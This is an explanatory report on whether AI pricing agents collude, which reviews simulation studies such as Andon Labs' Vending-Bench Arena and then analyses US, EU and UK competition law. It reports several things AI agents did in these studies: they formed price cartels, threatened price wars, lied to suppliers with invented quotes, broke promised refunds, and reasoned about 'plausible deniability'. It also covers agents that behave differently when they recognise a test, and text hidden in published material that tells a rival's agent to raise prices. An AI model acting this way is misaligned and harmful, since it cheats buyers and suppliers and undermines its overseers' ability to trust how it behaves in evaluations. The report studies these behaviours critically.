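Lee's own experiment tested whether it matters which models the sellers use. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods. Lee tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with 20 runs of each. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's result was negative because prices in 14 of its 20 runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because its agents competed hard.

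Mixing the models made no clear difference on average, with a profit gain of 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in the others. The particular combination seemed to matter more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers had a profit gain of 0.92, the highest of all. Gemini always opened at $3.00, above the other models' average opening prices, and both models almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods, so the market price stayed high. A market with one seller of each model had a profit gain of just 0.02. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the low profit gain in the market with one seller of each model is the best supported result.

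According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that when pairs of sellers chose quantities instead of prices, models from different companies colluded about as much as two copies of the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory how relying on the same model can make collusion easier for two sellers, but the experiments suggest that sellers don't need to share a model to collude.

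How an owner connects a model to the market may matter as much as which model they choose. Bichler and colleagues ran language models in their market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high, and buyers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 or 50 periods gradually lowered their prices towards the competitive level, and buyers received 95%. In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level.

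### The price leader often earns less

A seller that keeps its price high often earns less than a rival that undercuts it. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79, which gave the DeepSeek sellers about a fifth more profit. Once the market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only 22% of new undercuts. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

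Bichler and colleagues saw a starker version of this. In one run, an agent charged the maximum price throughout the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of those periods, and in the rest it charged slightly less and took every customer. Together they made nearly the full monopoly profit, of which the rival got 66%. Tolerating this may still have been reasonable for the first agent, since a price war would have left both with almost nothing. The researchers ran each such pairing only once, and which agent earned more varied with the set-up.

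An owner can profit from high prices that its own agent did nothing to start, and the agent that first raised the price may gain the least from it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) studied the stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel. According to Lee's summary, in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

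If the software had merely helped each station predict demand or control its costs, a single adopter should also have gained. The pattern fits tacit collusion better, because collusion requires at least two sellers. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that margins rose gradually, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

The study cannot show how the software kept margins up, because market data record the prices stations charged but not how rivals would have responded to price cuts that no station made. The programs may have learned to retaliate, or they may have drifted to high prices without either one ever testing a cut. Software can also raise prices just by reacting faster. Lee cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them.

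The petrol study also provides little evidence about language models, which few businesses used for pricing at the time. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues think such uses are still too recent to have produced much public data.

### How well the sceptics' objections hold up

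Sceptics have long argued that Q-learning agents take too long to train. Agents in the 2020 experiment needed about a million periods, which would take 114 years at one period per hour, about how often German petrol prices change. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) concludes that learning in the live market is probably infeasible, so a firm would have to train its agent in a simulation first. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that an agent trained with one partner tends to stop colluding when paired with another.

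Newer work largely answers this objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* describes more advanced algorithms that learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs. Language models need no extra training. In Lee's experiment, groups of Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, which would take less than a day if prices changed once an hour.

Another objection is that a smarter competitor could exploit a colluding agent. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, describes a test in which a more advanced learning program exploited a simple Q-learning agent instead of colluding with it. Language models are vulnerable too. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a program that used its rival's posted prices to calculate the profit every possible price would have earned. This program kept its price just below the language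 model's and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about half the maximum.

Exploiting a high price by undercutting it does not always help buyers, however. The undercutting agents in Lee's markets profited from the high price and had little reason to lower it. Buyers benefit only if the undercutting goes far enough to bring prices down across the whole market.

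The objection that the simulated markets are too simple has held up best. Nearly all the experiments have a few sellers with one product each, constant costs, and no new competitors. Q-learning also colludes less when it has more prices to choose from. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised the number of possible prices from 15 to 200 without extending the training, the collusion score fell from 0.64 to 0.23. A shop pricing to the cent between $1.50 and $2.50 has 101 options.

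The results do not depend on one exact design. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random noise, made demand differ between the sellers, or used different agents, and they found similar behaviour in auctions. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology simulated a financial market in which speculators traded using Q-learning algorithms. Fish and colleagues report that these speculators also sustained profits above the competitive level. However, nobody has shown that agents can keep prices high across thousands of products while new competitors enter and costs change.

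In many of the simulations where prices stayed low, the agents could not see each other's prices or never settled on a common one. A single message naming a price could solve both problems.

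## What agents do when they can message their rivals

Agents that can message their rivals often agree on prices within a few exchanges, and some do so after writing that it is illegal. How often they collude depends a lot on the model. In Andon Labs' tests during 2026, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels in every game it played against rivals, while its successor, Opus 5.5, turned down every opportunity to do so. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with few runs, and newer models often recognise that they are in a simulation.

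### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs built its first vending machine test to see whether models could stay on task for months, and many could not. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

Andon Labs later added a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena. As in the solo test, each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can, but all the vending machines stand at the same location. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option, so an agent that undercuts its rivals can take most of their sales. The agents can email one another, collaborate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own balance.

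If a rival misbehaves, an agent can use a tool for reporting unfair behaviour or write to a management address, but management never intervenes. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard target and no effective way to raise problems may learn that complaints change nothing.

In at least one version of the Arena, less profitable agents also faced shutdown. *Andon Labs*, an online guide to the company's work on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the prompt. A real owner could give instructions this blunt, but many would probably also mention customers or the law, so the Arena mainly shows what agents do when only profit counts.

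### From Opus 4.6's cartel to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 drew wide press coverage, including from Futurism, for forming a cartel in the Arena. Accounts of the cartel's size differ. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that the model recruited all three competitors, including an older Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions one partner, with which it fixed the price of bottled water.

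Andon Labs saw similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Besides forming cartels, these models used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and that the company found no deception. But the model still colluded at times. In one game it accepted a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also made deals to divide up the market.

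Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against agents that dropped below the agreed price. In one email it told a rival that it and an ally had much deeper reserves, so the rival would run out of money first. An agent with email can state the price it wants and what will happen to anyone who undercuts it. Agents that cannot communicate have to infer such threats from their rivals' prices, which was difficult in many of the experiments without messages because retaliation was weak.

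The next model, Claude Fable 5, was more inclined to start a cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could influence the competitor's prices.

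Because five games is a small sample, the company also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations of its own. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to collude.

Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. The share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high, so email volume explains only part of the difference.

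Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic, it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

When a price agreement breaks down, prices fall for a while, so a cartel that keeps collapsing costs buyers less than a stable one. The Arena may encourage cheating, because the agents know the game ends after a year, and a price war is little threat near the end. An agreement that breaks down in the Arena might last longer between real shops, which usually have no set closing date.

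### Opus 5.5 turns collusion down

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models against one another in four Arena games, and none colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time.

The change from Opus 5 is unlikely to be due to luck. If the two models had the same tendency to collude, a split of six games out of six against none out of four would occur about once in 210 times.

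But Opus 5 played against models that agreed to truces, whereas Opus 5.5 faced GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which did not collude either. A cartel needs at least two willing members, so the number of cartels depends partly on the other agents in the game. The thirty refusals are better evidence because each was Opus 5.5's own decision. Even so, a fairer comparison would put both models against the same rivals.

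The change suggests that the tendency to collude can vary from one capable model to the next. Over a few months, Anthropic's models went from forming cartels often to forming fewer, then many again, then none. An owner whose agent has behaved well therefore has reason to test it again after switching to a newer model.

The results for even newer models provide little evidence about collusion because they come from the solo test, where an agent has no other agents to collude with. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the solo ranking and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was twelfth.

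### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic ran a simpler experiment, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price alone. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. Dividing a market this way is explicit collusion even if no one mentions a specific price. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

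Exchanging messages seems to offset the difficulty of coordinating prices among many sellers. Without messages, Keppo and colleagues' groups of five never settled on a common price.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues used language models as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another directly. Their tendency to collude also varied between models and changed when they were under oversight or pressure from an authority figure.

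Anthropic then removed the private channel. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board where everyone listed their prices. Anthropic calls this collusion, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs who compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, close to wholesale. To tell the difference, we would need to know how far above wholesale the matched prices were, which Anthropic does not report. The price floors are much clearer evidence because the agents agreed to them in writing.

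Anthropic's explanation is that copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of its software experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Sellers that run on the same model may therefore settle on a price easily, which can end competition between them.

Agents can also break an agreement because they are too similar. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

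### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Agents in Andon Labs' simulation also deal with suppliers and customers, and misconduct has lasted longest in those dealings. All three models in the September test lied to suppliers.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This strict definition probably misses some lies, but the cases it includes are fairly convincing examples of lying.

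The most common lie is an invented quote from another supplier. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. When its supplier refused to give it a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

On another occasion, Opus 5.5 calculated a list of false prices. It assumed that it had been paying about 1.2 times a benchmark price for each product and set its claimed prices at 0.95 times the benchmark, so each was about 79% of what it had really paid. It told the new supplier that a previous distributor had charged these prices for months, although it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks.

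Earlier Claude models bargained in a similar way. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, while it was buying from the supplier's competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, it told another supplier that the first wholesaler's price was $2.45. It also lied to rivals, and its notes set out a policy of hiding shipments that a supplier had sent twice by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

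Some of the simulated suppliers are also dishonest, quoting unreasonable prices or changing the terms after agreeing a deal, and Andon Labs designed the test so that negotiation is key to success. An agent may well learn within a run that it has to bargain hard, but that does not explain why it lies to suppliers who have treated it fairly.

The agents also treated customers badly. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who complained about an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In its year-end review, the agent listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, or about $1.42 per simulated year. Opus 5.5 refused refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

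In the office shop, by contrast, Claude agents gave in to customers too easily. The models and instructions were different, and so were the customers, who could keep arguing and came back the next day. Andon Labs lists the weather, season, day of the week and price among the influences on sales in the simulation, but not the shop's reputation. If refusing refunds never reduces sales, an agent that aims only to increase its balance has no reason to pay them. A real shop would risk bad reviews and disputed card payments, and the business would be liable for refunds it owed by law.

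### Whether profit requires misconduct

Despite these examples, the results by model do not support the conclusion that an agent has to cheat to make money. The table compares each model's average balance after a year in the solo test with its conduct.

| Model | Average solo balance | Fixed prices with rivals | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | none reported | no |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | no | yes |
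| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | no | no |

GPT-6 Astra led the ranking in September and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied, which shows that an agent can earn more than most of its competitors without lying. Andon Labs notes that the best models tend to find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers, and neither requires an invented quote. Agents also seem to have plenty of room to improve honestly, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's average.

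Astra's lead does not prove that honesty pays best. An equally skilled but less honest model might have earned more, and invented quotes clearly worked in some negotiations. Astra also cost $810 to run for a simulated year, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. These fees reduce Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol, which lied, from about $1,090 to about $380.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, though mainly because of poor judgement rather than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership" in one run, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It did better when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned, possibly because it then filled its context window less often and remembered more. However, Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, possibly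 in part by lying.

The solo test has no rivals, so it cannot show whether price-fixing is profitable. A few Arena results hint that it may not be. Fable 5 started every cartel in its five games but finished behind GPT-5.5, which never joined one. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games without colluding. These results fit experiments without messaging, in which a seller that kept its price high often earned less than one that undercut it. A cartel member can also lose sales to a seller that stays outside the cartel.

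A cartel can overcharge every customer even if its organiser doesn't end up as the richest agent in the game. A better test of whether misconduct is profitable would be to run the same model many times against the same rivals, with and without a firm ban on lying and price-fixing.

### Why knowing the law was not enough

Several of the agents that fixed prices also identified it as illegal. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed price floors and a division of products. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but returned to the idea later in the same run.

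One reason is that the agents weighed the legal risk against the potential profit. Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and went ahead. Prompers and colleagues warned that an agent may treat competition law as a side-constraint on profit, which describes this behaviour quite well.

The water shops show how such reasoning can go wrong. An agreement at $2.50 earns each shop an extra $400 a week, or $20,000 over 50 weeks. Suppose an agent estimates a 1% chance that its owner will be fined $1 million. The expected fine is $10,000, so an agent that only compares costs and benefits would join the agreement. In the Arena, where management never intervenes, the expected fine is close to zero. An agent that treated the ban as a rule would not make this calculation.

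Fable 5 also suggested that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and reasoned that the worst outcome was a rival ignoring the proposal. Andon Labs thinks that models whose training rewarded bad behaviour are drawn to it but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses. The excuses are plain to read, but this explanation is a guess about training that the Arena cannot test.

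Opus 4.8 judged price coordination by the rules of the game instead of the law. It noticed that it had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but found nothing listing price coordination as an offence, and concluded that it was allowed. In another case it declined to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude because it valued ethics and integrity over short-term gains. An agent that refuses only because it expects a penalty may collude once it learns that nobody is checking.

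Memory may also play a part. An agent that rules out price-fixing early in a run may have no record of that decision months later unless it made a note.

Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it does, since quiet price coordination is harder to spot than outright fraud. Alternatively, insurance fraud may be easier for the model to recognise as a crime. An email exchange with a rival can begin with a harmless complaint about a price war and lead to an agreement on prices two replies later, without any single message looking like a crime.

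### Agents that recognise the test

Many of these agents knew or suspected that their market was not real. This makes their conduct hard to interpret, because the suspicion can make an agent behave better or worse than it would in a real market.

Sometimes an agent's suspicion that it was in a simulation served as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment since "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that lies to a supplier it thinks is imaginary may not lie to a real one. At other times, the suspicion discouraged misconduct, as when Opus 4.8 considered what punishments the designers might have programmed into the game.

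Fable 5.2 took this suspicion furthest. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the model recalled details from the published paper about the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than necessary. It finished the year with $9,628, compared with $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

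Work outside the vending tests suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very tentative, and cheating on a programming task is very different from forming a price cartel, but the results are still a reason for some suspicion of good behaviour in an obvious test.

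Test awareness probably does not explain why Opus 5.5 stopped colluding. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of how often a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. This happened in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. The rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is small compared with the drop in collusion, from six cartels in six games to none in four. Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the models behave better or worse, as cheema points out.

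Andon Labs could test whether telling agents they are in a benchmark affects price-fixing by repeating peralice's comparison in the Arena, with the same model and rivals and one added line that gives the agents this information.

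## When agents' conduct counts as an illegal agreement

Competition law bans agreements between competitors but not high prices. If the two water shops' agents email each other and settle on $2.50, courts in the United States, the EU and the UK would probably find illegal price-fixing, provided they treat the emails as the owners' acts. If the agents reach $2.50 by watching and matching each other's prices, the price is lawful. The shops face serious legal risk if a vendor pools their private data, but they are probably safe if they merely use the same model. These answers come from cases about people and simpler software, because no competition authority appears to have brought a case over an autonomous agent.

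### What the law requires

Under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, a claimant must show an agreement between at least two independent businesses and an unreasonable restraint of competition. Price-fixing is illegal per se, meaning that it automatically meets the second requirement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a ruling on hotel pricing software, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) explains that once a claimant proves a price-fixing agreement, the court does not consider its effects or the sellers' intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market in detail to see whether the agreement substantially harmed competition.

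Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements, decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" that can affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice requires less than an agreement. In a 1972 case about dye manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice described it as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Competitors who tell each other their planned prices can break this rule without promising anything. The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a nearly identical ban. According to Prompers and colleagues, fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover.

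The terms "tacit agreement" and "tacit collusion" are sometimes confused. US courts treat a tacit agreement, a real understanding that nobody put into words, like any other agreement. Tacit collusion, as economists use the term, does not require such an understanding.

### The agents email and agree

An emailed deal on price is the easiest case to classify as an illegal agreement, and the closest precedent also involves online sellers. In 2015 David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, agreed to plead guilty in a federal court in California to fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace and to pay a $20,000 fine. He and his competitors had agreed on prices and on the use of particular pricing algorithms, and Topkins wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The CMA's case against two British poster sellers followed the same pattern.

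In both poster cases, people made the agreement and software carried it out. Two AI agents can make an agreement and carry it out themselves. Their emails would prove the agreement in plain words, so any dispute would probably be about attribution, which is whether the law treats the agents' act as their owners' act.

A price-fixing agreement is illegal even if the parties cheat on it. Bea describes a 1960 case in which car dealers used a shared price list only as a starting point for their selling prices. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, still upheld their association's conviction. If an agent breaks its truces, as Claude Opus 5 did in the Arena, its owner could not use the broken promises as a defence.

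An agent might also receive a proposal, send no reply and raise its price. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case in *Eturas* (2016). Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In 2009 it sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, but some of the agencies said they had never read the message.

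The court held that if an agency knew of the message, judges could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the message to the authorities or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency had read it.

An agent normally reads every message it receives. If a court treated the agent's reading as the owner's knowledge, an owner could become party to a concerted practice without ever seeing the proposal to coordinate prices. No court seems to have decided this point. The owner's defence would be stronger if the agent kept charging less than the proposed price, and stronger still if it openly refused the proposal.

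US courts have drawn similar conclusions since *Interstate Circuit* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and demanded minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among them without proof that they had spoken to each other, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part anyway.

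If the rival does not act on the proposal, there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply. However, the FTC has treated unaccepted invitations to fix prices as an unfair method of competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Fable 5 was therefore wrong about US law when it reasoned in the Arena that the worst that could happen was a rival ignoring its proposal.

### The agents match prices without messages

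Suppose instead that neither agent sends anything, and prices rise from $1.70 to $2.50 as each follows the other. Bea writes that parallel conduct does not violate Section 1, even when each business watches its competitors and knows that their results depend on one another's decisions. EU law also lets a company adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel prices do not prove a concerted practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation.

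Claimants therefore look for facts that fit an agreement much better than independent choice, which US lawyers call plus factors. Examples include secret meetings, a sudden price rise that costs do not explain, and a step that would have made no business sense unless the seller knew its rivals would follow.

Fast repricing weakens this last kind of evidence. Suppose one water shop raises its price to $2.50 alone and loses all its customers until the other shop follows. This costs it $100 in profit if the other shop takes a week to respond, but only about $14 if it responds within a day. Success would bring an extra $400 a week, so a shop has reason to try this on its own even if success is unlikely. An agent's price rise therefore looks ordinary where the same rise by a shopkeeper with printed price tags would have looked suspicious.

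An agent's records might provide better evidence of an agreement, but only if they show contact with the rival. If the agent merely wrote that it expected the rival to follow a price rise, its decision was still independent.

Competitors can make contact through their agents as well as by email. Prompers and colleagues describe how competitors could hide text in material they publish regularly, for example in white letters on a white background, telling each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. People would see nothing unusual. Competitors who did this knowingly would be coordinating, not just matching each other's prices.

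Public announcements can also amount to an illegal agreement. In 2016 the European Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping companies to change how they announced price increases. The Commission was concerned that the announcements gave customers little information they could rely on but helped the companies signal their plans to one another. A price on a shop's website carries much less legal risk because customers can buy at that price.

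### A vendor pools both shops' data

The main US dispute over pooled data concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products used private data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend prices to each of them. It also alleges that built-in rules called guardrails overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software.

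Steptoe, a US law firm, quotes the government's theory that each landlord hands over data on the understanding that its rivals will do the same and that all of them will benefit. The government did not claim that the landlords had negotiated rents with each other. Steptoe says the government conceded that landlords usually did not accept the recommendations for new leases. The government's case therefore depended more on the exchange of information than on landlords following the software's recommendations.

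RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department describes the main terms:

- When recommending a rent, the software may use only the owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and each must set its own limits for accepting recommendations automatically.
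- Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

If similar terms applied to a vendor of shop agents, the vendor could not use one water shop's sales records to recommend a price to the other. But the Justice Department stresses that it chose the terms for rental housing, where most leases last a year. Year-old data might reveal little about the price of bottled water, and a different period might suit a market where prices change every day.

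A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Renters had brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court in Tennessee has approved the settlements in those cases too, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

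Some public authorities are still suing. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, a judge allowed the District of Columbia and four states to seek fines and injunctions, but barred claims on behalf of residents because the private settlements already covered them. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the District's March 2027 jury trial date.

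Because of the settlements, neither the federal case nor the renters' case produced a ruling on whether RealPage's arrangement broke the law. According to Steptoe, the judge in the renters' case rejected the claim that it was illegal per se but let a claim under the rule of reason go ahead. Under the rule of reason, the buyers of water would have to prove that the pooling harmed competition, which usually takes expensive economic evidence. Pooling is therefore risky for the shops in the United States, but not clearly illegal. EU law is stricter, since exchanging current private price information through a third party can itself be a concerted practice if the competitors know what is happening.

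### Both shops use the same model

Now suppose that both shops run their agents on the same model, but each agent sees only its own shop's records and the other shop's public prices. *Gibson* is the closest precedent. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed GuestRev, Cendyn's program for recommending room prices. The hotels had adopted it one by one over about ten years. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. Each hotel gave Cendyn private data, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software.

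The Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels in August 2025. Each licence was an agreement, but it required the hotel to pay for software and left it free to set its own prices. Bea compares Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but they still compete for customers. Arcieri (2026) reports in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it, and appeals courts elsewhere in the country can still disagree.

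A vendor of autonomous agents should not rely too heavily on *Gibson*. Judge Bea left open whether a business restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. An autonomous agent comes closer to having that control than a program that only recommends prices, because it changes prices without the owner's approval, although the owner can usually override it. He also noted that the result might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

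The market research comparison also fits agents less well than it fits hotel software, because a research report only informs a decision, while an agent makes it. Copies of one model often make the same choice, which can keep prices high, but sellers using different models have also kept prices high. Sharing a model is weak evidence of an agreement, and sellers may not even know that they are doing it.

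The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the Ninth Circuit panel should have examined the licences' effects under the rule of reason instead of exempting them at the start. Before the ruling, US antitrust agencies had taken a broader view of shared software. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports their argument that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. The agencies also argued that signing up with a common vendor can amount to accepting an invitation to act together.

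The water shops can probably share a model lawfully if they don't pool data. This is more certain in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. In the EU, much may depend on what the owners know. If two owners knew that a vendor's agent steered all its customers towards $2.50, their position would be closer to that of the Lithuanian travel agencies.

### Whether software can agree

One objection to treating the agents' emails as an agreement is that software has no mind with which to agree. US courts often describe a conspiracy as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and an owner who does not know about the emails has made no such commitment.

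US contract law already recognizes agreements made by software. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two parties' "electronic agents" can form a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the software did. If an agent can bind its owner to buy 500 bottles of water this way, it would be odd if an exchange between agents about the price of those bottles did not count as an agreement. Contract law does not control competition law, but it shows that courts can find an agreement without asking whether the software has a mind.

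Companies have no minds of their own, yet courts find from their employees' conduct that they have agreed on prices. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to algorithms in its Horizontal Guidelines. A court that follows this reasoning would ask whether the two businesses coordinated, without having to decide whether an AI system understands a promise. The agents' emails would be evidence of how the businesses coordinated.

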